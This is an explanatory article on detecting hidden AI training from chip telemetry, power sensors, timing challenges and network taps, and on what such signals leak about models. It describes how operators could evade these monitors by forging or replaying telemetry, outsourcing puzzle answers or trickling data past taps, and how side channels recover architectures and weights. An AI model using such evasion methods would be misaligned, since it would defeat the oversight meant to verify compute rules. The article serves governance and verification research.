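# Monitoring AI training through power and hardware signals: privacy, detection and evasion

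## What a monitor of AI training has to find out

Monitoring AI training through power and hardware signals means measuring the physical effects of computation, such as the electricity a chip draws or the memory it fills, to work out what kind of job the chip is doing. Researchers have proposed it as a way to enforce rules on the development of powerful AI models. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or a body set up by several governments, needs to determine reliably what the chips are doing. The operator, who runs the chips, may want to hide training and does not want to hand over its model or data for the check.

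### Why rules turn on large training runs

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, until its predictions improve. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes frontier training runs that occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and leave a large physical and logistical footprint, whereas copying a finished model leaves almost no trace. A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model spreads therefore has the most evidence to work with during training. The amount of computation, which a developer can estimate before starting, is also a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

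US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but SB 53, a California law from the same year, uses the same figure to define a frontier model. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip when the order came out, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 1.16 million chip-days at full speed. A developer with 30,000 of these chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would exceed the threshold in a little over three months.

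The number of operations used in training is only a proxy for danger. Shavit conceded that nobody can yet predict a model's specific capabilities from its training computation, and that a rule on large runs would miss small runs and the fine-tuning of existing models, which can also cause harm. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also plan for the possibility that developers will learn to spread a run over several small data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms will get more capability from the same computation.

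Discussion of rules on AI development resumed in 2026 under the name "pacing", which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Fortune (2026) reported in July that researchers had signed an open letter saying the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, called giving outside evaluators employee-like access the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. He also listed the difficulty of verifying compliance among the problems of a global deal.

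Official commitments are more limited. Six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary framework, agreed to hire external auditors for model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The United States and China plan to exchange testing practices and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As reported, neither arrangement includes a check on what the chips in a data centre are computing.

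The explicit call for such a check comes from outside government. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report how they divide their computation between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and auditors to verify the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development, even one that doesn't cap computation, fails if a company can do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Amodei later said he would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety improvements, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but an agency would still have to know that such a model was being trained in order to stop the training. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but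 could after five years of serious effort.

### Inside a training step

A training run repeats one cycle thousands or millions of times. In the forward pass, the chips feed a batch of examples through the model and compare its predictions with the right answers. The loss measures the size of the error. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The optimizer update then changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so the chips have to hold and rewrite several numbers for every weight.

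In large runs, chips also have to synchronize. Each group of chips computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and the groups must combine their gradients before the update so that their copies of the model don't diverge. Fast chips wait for slow ones, so thousands of chips tend to work hard and pause together. The rate at which they repeat the training step, often about once a second, is the run's cadence.

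Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass. A language model first processes the whole prompt and then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights stay fixed, so there are no gradients to combine and no optimizer to run. The load depends on when requests arrive, so two chips that serve different customers don't need to run in sync. Some of this difference from training can be detected from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and found that the optimizer update made training particularly easy to recognise.

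Training also takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a table of weights W, with m rows and n columns, by a list of n numbers x that represents the token. The forward pass computes y = Wx, which takes mn multiplications and about as many additions, so 2mn operations, or two per weight. The backward pass starts with g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and computes two products, each taking another 2mn operations. The first, Wᵀg, passes the gradient to the layer below. The second, gxᵀ, is the gradient for the weights, which the chip adds to a running total over the batch. Training therefore takes six operations per weight for each token, while inference, which runs only the forward pass, takes two.

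The rule fits real models well. Chinchilla, the DeepMind language model in Shavit's title, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Six times their product is 5.9 × 10^23 operations, close to the 5.76 × 10^23 that Shavit lists. The optimizer adds little to this count because it runs once per step, and a step may cover millions of tokens. The ratio of training operations to forward-pass operations depends on the method. It rises to about four when developers save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass. It falls to about two with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added parameters, because the original weights need no gradient of their own.

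Training takes three times as many operations per token as inference, but a verifier outside the building cannot see tokens. A chip at full load performs roughly the same number of operations per second in both, processing three times as many tokens during inference, so a data centre running at full load could be doing either.

### Three questions for a monitor

Whether machines are training a model and how much computation they have performed are therefore separate questions. A monitor can recognise training by its pattern: a steady cadence, chips that pause together, and an optimizer update at the end of each step. But this pattern may not show whether the run will reach 10^26 operations. Measuring the total means adding up the computation on every chip over the full length of the run. Energy use helps only within limits, because chips differ in how much computation they perform per joule.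 Even a monitor that knew a hall of machines had performed 10^26 operations last quarter might still not know whether the hall had trained anything.

Finding out which rule a training run breaks is harder still. Shavit listed four properties that a rule might depend on: total training computation, the contents of the training data, the settings of the run (such as how much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task) and the finished model's test results. Only the first is a physical quantity. Shavit wrote that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A power reading therefore cannot show that a data set contains material on cyberattacks, though it can give an inspector grounds to ask for records.

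### Who runs the chips

How far a verifier can trust its readings depends on what the operator controls. A cloud tenant rents chips in someone else's data centre and controls only the software it runs on them. The tenant can change its program, but the data centre's owner controls the meters, the cabling and usually the chips' built-in software, and could take readings for the verifier. The tenant wants to protect its weights, training data, code and settings, and whatever its customers type in, and may want to keep all of that from the owner too.

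A hardware owner controls the whole site, so even the chips' own reports may be false. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator can spoof or replay the telemetry of NVIDIA's chips, meaning the readings a chip gives about itself through software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that a resourceful adversary can modify or virtualize the chip, so a verifier can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. The owner also has more to keep secret, including any models of its own, how full the site is, who rents it and when a big project begins. Harack and colleagues assume that the users will include intelligence agencies and militaries, in which case a state may regard the pattern of activity itself as secret.

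Shavit proposed planning for a "covert adversary", an operator who may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only while still able to appear compliant. The chance of being caught itself deters such an operator, so it matters how good the detector is.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A detector has a detection rate, the share of training that it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of permitted activity that it wrongly flags as training. For example, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, using simulated power data and assuming an operator who did not try to hide the training.

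Suppose a verifier with a detector of that quality makes 10,000 observations, and 100 of them are of training. The detector flags 96 of the 100, but it also flags 1% of the 9,900 permitted observations, which makes 99 false alarms. Just over half of the 195 alarms are false, even though both error rates are low. If only ten of the observations were of training, about ten alarms in eleven would be false. If 100 were of training and the detection rate stayed the same, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about ten, and nine alarms in ten would be genuine. Hidden training is presumably rare, so the false-alarm rate largely determines how much of their time inspectors spend on real violations.

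The meaning of a detector's error rates also depends on whether they are measured per time window or per run. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of windows would raise about three false alarms a day at an honest site. False alarms would be rare if it wrongly flagged 1% of whole runs instead.

### Shavit's proposal and the gap in it

Shavit's 2023 paper was an early attempt to design a complete system for verifying rules on training, and it did not rely on power readings. The system centres on a log on each chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage. It would also record in the log a hash of the copy, a short code that anyone can recompute from the data but nobody can use to recover the data. The operator would separately keep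 a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. When an inspector later found a hash on a chip, the operator would have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides would check the transcript by rerunning selected segments on a small, isolated cluster that both trust, so that the verifier never sees the raw material. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards to make sure nobody trains on unregistered hardware.

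Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. Say a run occupies a share q of the operator's chips, each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, and the run lasts one monitoring period of T days. A chip from the run then holds at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−fT), and a randomly chosen chip is incriminating with probability q(1 − e^(−fT)). To catch the run with probability p, the verifier must inspect at least

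s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

chips. Take an operator with 100,000 H100s who performs 10^25 operations in 30 days, which at full speed needs almost 4% of the chips. With one snapshot every ten days, each inspection has a chance of about 3.7% of finding evidence, and a little over 60 inspections a month give a 90% chance of catching the run. For a world stock of ten million faster chips, Shavit arrived at about 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs.

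Several parts of the design do not exist yet. Other researchers have forged training records that passed the checks in earlier schemes, and Shavit left a secure version to future work. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 lack the necessary security features. A more basic problem, and the one that leads to power monitoring, is determining whether a chip is training a neural network and should therefore be keeping a log. Chips used for training also run climate models and other scientific work, which the rules would exempt, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell the difference. Until someone finds one, some chips have to stay outside the system, and the verifier can vouch only for those the operator agrees to have monitored. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that many proposed rules on computation implicitly depend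 on someone being able to identify training reliably.

### More observation, more exposure

Physical signals are an attractive way to fill the gap because a sensor can be content-agnostic, meaning that it reads no weights, data or code directly. But a power trace is a side channel, a physical by-product of computation that carries information about it, and the detail that helps a verifier recognise an optimizer update may also reveal something about the model being updated. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements. Companies have already faced it with human observers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that AI developers have given embedded evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

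Monitoring also changes what operators do, because an operator who knows which signal the verifier watches can try to manipulate it. For this reason, Shavit saw value in verifiers keeping some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, but outside researchers cannot try to break a secret test. A better detector may also lead the operator to target another part of the monitoring process. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a monitor to recordings of a chip's permitted work and flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. But if the operator was already training while the verifier made the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training later and raise no alarm about the declared work.

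## Choosing what to measure and who controls the sensor

A verifier can take readings at several points between the inside of a chip and the cables that leave the building. Readings from inside the chip are easy to collect and cover many quantities, but they usually pass through software that the operator runs. The verifier can own sensors further out, but someone has to install them and they measure less about each chip.

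### Counters on the chip

NVIDIA's chips measure their own activity, and software can read these measurements through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second. GPU utilization is the share of time in which the chip is running any program at all, and memory utilization is the share of time in which it is reading or writing its memory. The other seven are the amount of memory in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the processing cores and of the memory, and the rates at which data leaves and enters the chip over PCIe, its connection to the host computer. Because GPU utilization measures only time, it can be 100% while most of the chip's cores are idle. Power draw helps distinguish a chip in that state from one whose cores are mostly busy.

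Every NVIDIA chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these counters, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip. A data centre needs only a small program to collect the readings. Taking them much more often would add little, because the chip refreshes its values only tens of times a second, according to Gargiulo and Kulp.

NVML shows how busy a chip is but reveals little about which operations it performs. NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring tool, DCGM, adds some of this detail, such as the activity of the tensor cores (the circuits that multiply matrices) and the traffic between chips. Profilers provide more by counting the operations and memory accesses of each kernel, a small program that carries out one step, such as a matrix multiplication.

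WAVE, a system for checking the size of a model during inference, relies on a profiler called Nsight Compute. Larger models perform more arithmetic and load more data in each layer, so the profiler's counts of these operations put upper and lower bounds on the model's size. Rahman and Tajdari put the profiling overhead at 1200–5300%, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. The WAVE team's published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes a test that times inference with and without the profiler on three types of chip. Its documentation describes the test but gives no percentage to compare with theirs.

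Much of that overhead probably comes from the tool, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as a debugging profiler not meant for continuous use. *Penrose* (Davies, 2025) presents a way to collect performance counters at full speed on existing chips, with measurements from 32 chips running 154 applications. But it combines encrypted readings from many users into statistics for chip designers, whereas a verifier needs to know what a particular operator's chips are doing. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes extra circuits that would compare a program's counters with a reference recording while the program runs. The slowdown is minimal because the comparison happens alongside the main work, but the design requires new chips.

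### Timing and memory challenges

A verifier that trusts neither the chip nor its host computer can give the chip a puzzle and time the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer arrives late. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues built four such tests, each of which stresses a different part of the chip.

In a proof-of-work puzzle, the chip searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p attempts on average. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of n solving times has a relative standard error of 1/√n. Detecting a 10% slowdown at two standard errors therefore takes about 400 puzzles.

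A verifiable delay function gives steadier times. The chip performs a long chain of squarings, each using the previous result, so using more cores doesn't make it faster. The time grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. But this test runs on the chip's general-purpose cores, and modern AI models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores.

Monfared and colleagues had an H100 multiply square matrices with 32,768 rows to load its tensor cores. The verifier can check that C is the product of A and B without repeating the multiplication, by picking a random list of numbers r and testing whether A(Br) equals Cr. For matrices with n rows, a full multiplication takes about 2n³ operations and each check about 6n². At this size, five checks take roughly 1/2,200 as many operations as the multiplication. If each r is made up of random zeros and ones, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32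 chance of passing all five.

The fourth test checks whether a block of data has stayed in the chip's own memory. The verifier first fills part of that memory with random data that the operator cannot compress. Later, at an unpredictable moment, it sends a fresh random number and asks for a hash that depends on both the number and scattered pieces of the data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. The delay is roughly the amount of data fetched divided by the speed of the connection. With 60 GB of data on an H100, it exceeded 350 milliseconds.

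Other work on the chip affected the results of every test. On a T4, an older and smaller chip, proof-of-work puzzles took longer when a 1.1-billion-parameter language model was running than when no model was, and longer still with a 7-billion-parameter model. Heavier use of the tensor cores slowed the matrix puzzles more. In the memory test, a 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the verifier's data out of the H100's memory, and the response time rose visibly.

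These methods use different amounts of power, computing time and memory. Proof-of-work puzzles, delay functions and matrix puzzles ran continuously, drew extra power and took computing time from the language model. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had a negligible effect on power and speed, but it used 60 GB, three-quarters of the memory on a standard 80 GB H100. It would suit a chip that the operator has declared idle better than one serving a large model.

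Monfared and colleagues tested their method only against inference, so a late answer shows that a chip is busy, not that it is training. They set no formal thresholds and measured no detection or false-alarm rates, and they call the measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs. An operator could also have another chip of the same type answer the puzzles. Their proposed fingerprint, based on small rounding differences in arithmetic, identifies a chip's model but not the individual chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses finer timing differences between the chip's processing blocks and regions of its memory to help cloud tenants check which physical chip runs their job.

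### Sensors on the power supply

A current probe measures the chip's current without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that responds to the magnetic field of a changing current, around the supply wires of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. The clamp does not slow the chip. The signal from AI work lay mostly below 20 kHz, and keeping one reading in 256, about 39,000 a second, had little effect on the results, so they could have used a much slower recorder. Even at that rate, one chip would produce more than three billion readings a day, compared with fewer than 800,000 from the nine NVML counters.

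This type of coil responds only to frequencies above 34 Hz, so it misses the steady part of the current, and a verifier cannot add up its readings to find the energy used. A training cadence of once a second is also too slow for the coil to register directly, though it shows up as a recurring change in the faster signal.

Installing the probes is the larger difficulty. The chip in the experiment was a plug-in card with its own power cable, but many data-centre chips sit on a shared board and have no separate cable to clamp. A site with 100,000 chips would need a probe for each chip monitored at this level of detail. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access, protection against tampering with the probes, and probably a continuous presence on site.

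A meter on the supply of a rack, hall or whole site is much easier to install, but it measures only the total. Suppose each chip's power fluctuates by σ around its average. If 10,000 chips fluctuate independently, many of the rises and falls cancel, and the total fluctuates by about √10,000 × σ, or 100σ. A hidden run on 100 chips working in step also produces a swing of 100σ, which is no larger than the background, although the verifier can still detect a regular rhythm by averaging over many cycles. Cooling equipment and backup batteries complicate the signal further. Many billing meters also report only every 15 minutes, which is too slow to register a rhythm that repeats once a second.

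### Network taps

Power readings show how hard machines are working. A network tap copies the traffic on a data cable, so a verifier can check what went into the machines and what came out. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) describes passive taps, which use an optical splitter to divert part of the light from one fibre into another. This weakens the original signal but doesn't delay it. An active tap receives the whole signal and sends it on. This takes longer, but the device can also even out the timing of messages and rewrite their headers, since an operator might hide information in either.

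The verifier does not have to see the traffic. The tap computes a hash of each message, adds the time, signs the record and sends it to the verifier, while the operator keeps the message. Later the verifier can choose a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the operator's declarations. This is close to Shavit's on-chip log, except that the hash comes from a device on the cable. The operator can check that the tap sends only hashes by placing a passive tap on its output and recomputing the hashes.

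Tapping the edge of a data centre is cheap because little traffic crosses it. For a unit of 256 chips serving a language model, nacicankaya estimates 385,000 output tokens a second at about 250 bytes each, or 0.77 gigabits a second. A site with 200,000 chips has just under 800 such units and sends out about 600 gigabits a second. Even if the true figure were 100 times higher, about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each could handle it. That comes to $885,000, or about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The estimate excludes inspectors and secure facilities. Similar devices already work at scale at the German stock exchange, which uses dozens of them to record trading traffic.

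Edge taps work because an operator outside the building must send instructions in and, usually, get a trained model out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that would make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared work over the tapped wires. By nacicankaya's rough and untested estimate, about 100 bits a second might still get through. At that rate, sending out the weights of a 70-billion-weight model, stored at 16 bits each, would take about 355 years, but ten kilobytes of instructions could enter in about 13 minutes. Edge taps are therefore better at keeping a hidden model inside the building than at preventing its training. They also don't stop anyone from carrying a disk out of the building.

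Taps inside the data centre can observe training more directly, because chips in a distributed run exchange gradients over the network. nacicankaya estimates that tapping the storage network would cost 0.3–0.5% as much as the data centre, and tapping the optical links between chips 0.2–1.5%, depending on how far in the taps go. The traffic between chips is so heavy that the verifier would have to sample it at random, and it is not yet clear whether every fibre has enough light to spare for a splitter. Links within a rack are often copper, which passive splitters can't tap. Tapping copper would require new electronics, help from equipment makers and at least a year before manufacturing could begin. A tap also misses any traffic that stays below its level of the network. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a tap between pods could miss an entire frontier training run.

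### Many slow channels or one fast one

| Channel | What it measures | How often | Cost to the workload | Who controls the reading | What has to be installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML counters | Activity, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and data transfer | Once a second in current work | None measurable | The operator's software, or the cloud provider if the operator is a tenant | A collection program, plus protected hardware if the operator owns the chip |
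| Profiling counters | Operations and memory accesses of each kernel | Every kernel | 1200–5300% with Nsight Compute, according to Rahman and Tajdari | As for NVML | A profiler, or new circuits on the chip |
| Timing and memory challenges | Time taken to answer a puzzle | Continuously, or at random intervals | Power and speed, or most of the chip's memory | The verifier times the answer, but the operator's machine computes it | Puzzle software, and a block of data for the memory test |
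| Current probe | Changes in one chip's supply current | 10 million times a second in the H200 test | None | The verifier | A clamp and recorder for each chip, with tamper protection |
| Rack or facility meter | Total power of many machines | Depends on the meter | None | Whoever owns the meter | A meter on each supply line |
| Network tap | Hashes and times of messages | Every message at the edge, samples between chips | Slight delay with active taps | The verifier, with the operator checking the output | A splitter or relay on every relevant cable |

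Classifiers using NVML counters and classifiers using a current probe were both about 97–98% accurate when nobody tried to hide training, though they were tested on different data, so accuracy without evasion gives a verifier little reason to prefer either. NVML's several slow channels allow cross-checks, for example between power draw and memory use, while the probe's single fast channel can capture an event that lasts a few milliseconds. The more important difference is how well each method works when the operator controls the source of the data.

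An operator can forge telemetry by reporting values that the chip never measured. It can also replay telemetry by sending a recording of permitted work while the chip trains a model. Replays are especially hard for a classifier to catch because the recording does show permitted work, so even a perfect classifier would label it as permitted. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that improving the classifier cannot solve this problem.

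Cloud tenants usually cannot do either, so a provider can use NVML to monitor its customers on today's chips. A regulator that relies on those readings has to trust the provider. If the provider is the suspect, the regulator needs its own sensor or chips whose readings the owner cannot alter.

A meter owned by the verifier can expose some forgeries, since the power that the chips report should roughly match what the building draws. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar check on a small scale, comparing a desktop chip's reported power with a smart plug's readings during 49 workloads. But the comparison tests only the power counter, and an operator could keep the total plausible by replaying a recording with about the right power draw.

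### Making telemetry trustworthy

For chips that the operator owns, Rahman and Tajdari specify three hardware protections. A tamper-resistant read path must carry values from the counters to the monitor through firmware or an isolated part of the chip that the owner cannot change. The chip must sign its readings with a key held in hardware and include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the owner cannot pass off old readings as new. Secure boot must check the monitoring program before it starts, so that the owner cannot run a version that labels everything as inference. All three are needed because a chip with a secure signing key but an unprotected read path would put a valid signature on false values.

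Current products have some of the parts needed to monitor usage reliably. NVIDIA signs the firmware on its chips, and the H100 has a confidential computing mode, which runs work inside a trusted execution environment that the host computer cannot inspect and can prove to an outsider that the environment is genuine. But Monfared and colleagues found no trustworthy mechanism for monitoring usage on current commercial chips. The H100 has no sealed log, and a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Confidential computing gives telemetry some protection but does not guarantee an accurate record of how much work the chip has done.

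The mode was designed to protect a customer's data, which can conflict with monitoring. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference lists counters among the debugging features that a trusted execution environment disables, so a monitor that relies on profiling might lose its readings. NVIDIA also does not promise protection against advanced physical attacks, and researchers have already broken the mode at low cost. Such attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing because the suspect may own the building and have physical access to the chip. In June 2026, Gloria Z wrote in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that it was still unclear whether these environments' security assumptions were acceptable for verifying compliance with AI rules.

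None of these studies identifies a chip on sale in 2026 that combines all three protections and sends signed, replay-proof counters to an outside verifier. Rahman and Tajdari treat building such a chip as the next problem, and their results for an operator who owns the hardware depend on having one. A current probe also needs protection, since an owner could move the clamp or interfere with the recorder. But the verifier can design that equipment itself and fit it to existing machines, without waiting for a chip maker to change its products.

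## What power and hardware signals reveal about a model and its data

Protecting a sensor against tampering makes its readings more trustworthy but does not limit what they reveal. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes its nine NVML counters as privacy-preserving because they record physical effects "without accessing model weights, training data, or hyperparameters". The counters do not access these things, but that does not rule out inferring them from the readings. A household electricity meter records only electricity use, yet its readings show when the residents get up and when they go on holiday.

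To show that physical signals can identify a workload, Rahman and Tajdari cite research that recovered a neural network's layout from the magnetic field around a power cable. The same finding is also evidence against calling such signals private. How serious the problem is depends on what the operator wants to protect: the weights, the training data, the text that users type in, the model's architecture and settings, or just the fact that a run is under way.

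### What the readings show directly

Power and hardware signals reveal some commercial facts with almost no inference. Utilization, one of the nine counters, shows how busy each chip is. A power record shows roughly when a large run started, how long it lasted and whether it stopped and restarted. A run on 10,000 chips for 100 days takes 24 million chip-hours, so anyone with the record could estimate its cost at about $48 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. A competitor could use the same record to guess when the next model will be ready.

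A verifier that enforces a limit on total computation has to learn some facts about the model and its data, and it can work out others from them without a fast sensor. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so anyone who knows the total computation and the number of weights can calculate how many tokens the developer trained on. Multiplying the rate of training steps by the length of the run gives the number of steps. Dividing the number of tokens by the number of steps then gives the batch size, which is one of the settings that developers tune.

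### Architecture and hyperparameters

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers. Its hyperparameters are the values the developer chooses before training, such as the width of each layer or the batch size. Researchers have recovered architectures and layer settings from several kinds of physical signal, usually while the model was answering requests.

The closest test of the claim about NVML counters used two of the nine, power and temperature, on a data-centre chip. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read both about seven times a second for 120 seconds on an NVIDIA A40. Any user of the chip can take these readings without administrator rights. The researchers used them to identify which of four families a language model belonged to, with 89% accuracy on average. Within two of the families, they could tell the models apart without error by their number of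 layers or attention heads (parts of a layer that work in parallel). Their accuracy in identifying the family stayed at about 89% while a second job ran on the chip.

Chaudhuri and colleagues had to distinguish among only eight language models, all of which they had recorded beforehand. The largest had about three billion weights. Their result therefore does not show that the same readings would reveal an unfamiliar design. They also read the counters seven times as often as Rahman and Tajdari did. But the models differed partly in how quickly they warmed up the chip over two minutes, and readings taken once a second would probably still capture that. When the researchers reported the leak, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing.

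Researchers have used faster sensors to recover network designs without choosing from a list of known ones. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a graphics card's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. On a Titan V, a desktop card, they labelled 96.8% of the signal with the right type of operation. They recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. They also estimated the settings of individual layers, such as the size of an image filter, with 96–97% accuracy. The reconstructed networks, trained from scratch on a standard set of small images, performed almost as well as the originals.

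An observer with an antenna can identify a model's layers and their settings from metres away, without reaching the cable. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna that fits in a backpack and took eight million readings a second. They tested five desktop cards, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 4060 Ti, on 260 architectures new to their system. At one metre, they labelled 97.6% of the signal with the right layer type and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. On one of the cards, these figures were still above 86% and 81% at five metres, but accuracy on layer type fell to 42% at seven metres. A concrete wall lowered accuracy on layer settings only slightly, from 88.4% to 85.7%.

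These results all concern a model's architecture, and Xiao and colleagues explicitly excluded weights from their study. An architecture can still be worth stealing because developers spend heavily on finding a good one. Knowing it also helps an attacker fool the model. When Xiao and colleagues altered images to make a classifier mislabel them, using the recovered architecture raised their success rate by roughly 20 percentage points compared with using a mixture of common designs. If a developer has already published a model's architecture, an attacker learns nothing new by recovering it.

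It is unclear how well these results apply to a large training run. In most of the tests, a single chip ran an entire small model, whereas a frontier model is split across many chips, each doing only part of the work. Neighbouring machines would add noise, and Xiao and colleagues' system lost accuracy when it was trained on one generation of cards and applied to another. On the other hand, the architecture usually stays the same for the whole run, so an observer with 100 days of readings could look for the same pattern in millions of training steps. By comparison, the antenna recordings lasted about a tenth of a second on average.

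### Weights

Weights are much harder to recover. Maia and colleagues found that their signal depended on the kind of operation and the size of the input, but not on the particular numbers in the calculation. This is plausible for a slow sensor, because each reading combines so many operations that a single weight makes only a tiny difference. On an H100, a counter read once a second combines up to 10^15 operations in one value, and a probe that takes 10 million readings a second still combines about 100 million in each.

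A much faster sensor right next to the chip can pick up differences caused by the numbers being processed. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held an electromagnetic probe over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for robots and other devices. They took 20 billion readings a second, or about 22 for each cycle of the chip's 920 MHz clock. They recovered all 288 weights, one byte each, in the first layer of a two-layer network. To do this, they needed tens or hundreds of thousands of recordings and control over the network's inputs.

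Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover a language model's weights from a distance. They ran a Llama model with one billion weights on an RTX 4090, a desktop card, while an antenna one metre away behind glass took four million readings a second. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to determine the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the true value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. This is evidence that the weights leak, but the researchers say exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

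Neither of these machines is a data-centre chip, and a verifier would be unlikely to install either sensor. A current probe can take readings faster than the distant antenna did, but it measures supply current, whereas the antenna picked up radiation at the chip's clock frequency. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the signal from AI work in an H200's supply current lay mostly below 20 kHz, so it can carry less detail about individual weights.

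An observer needs many recordings of the same weights in use to find a faint effect in noisy readings. A model that serves customers uses the same weights for weeks or months, but training changes them at every step, which leaves an observer less time to record any one set of values. By this reasoning, monitoring chips puts a model's weights at more risk when the chips are serving the finished model than when they are training it, though the studies above did not compare the two.

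### Counting what a record can hold

There is one argument about weights that does not depend on the skill of the observer. Let W stand for the weights, Y for the verifier's record and K for everything the observer already knows. In information theory, the amount that the record adds to the observer's knowledge of the weights is the mutual information I(W; Y | K), measured in bits. It obeys

I(W; Y | K) ≤ H(Y) ≤ the number of bits in Y,

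where H(Y) is the information content of the record. In other words, a record cannot give away more than it can hold.

Take a model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, so 2 TB in all. Suppose that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that each reading takes up 16 bits, except for the current probe, which uses 12. Assume also that a facility meter takes two readings a second, that a monitor reads the nine NVML counters once a second, and that a probe takes 10 million readings a second. The records then have these sizes:

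- Facility meter: 2 × 2 bytes × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 35 MB for the whole run.
- NVML counters: 9 × 2 bytes × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 156 MB per chip, or 1.6 TB for 10,000 chips.
- Current probe: 10 million × 1.5 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.3 TB per chip per day.

The facility meter's record is too small to contain the model's weights, so no future technique for analysing power data could recover the whole model from it. Even if every reading encoded only weights, the record could hold at most 17 million of the trillion. At four bytes a second, the meter would take almost 16,000 years to record all 2 TB. Developers often compress weights to four bits each, but this would shrink the model to 500 GB, still about 14,000 times the size of the record.

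The limit protects only what the observer does not already know. Many developers fine-tune an open model with LoRA, and Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief then needs only the added weights. Ten million added weights at two bytes each would take up 20 MB, which would fit in the meter's record. The record's size therefore no longer rules out theft, but a single meter reading combines the work of thousands of chips, and there is no reason to think anyone could extract individual weights from it.

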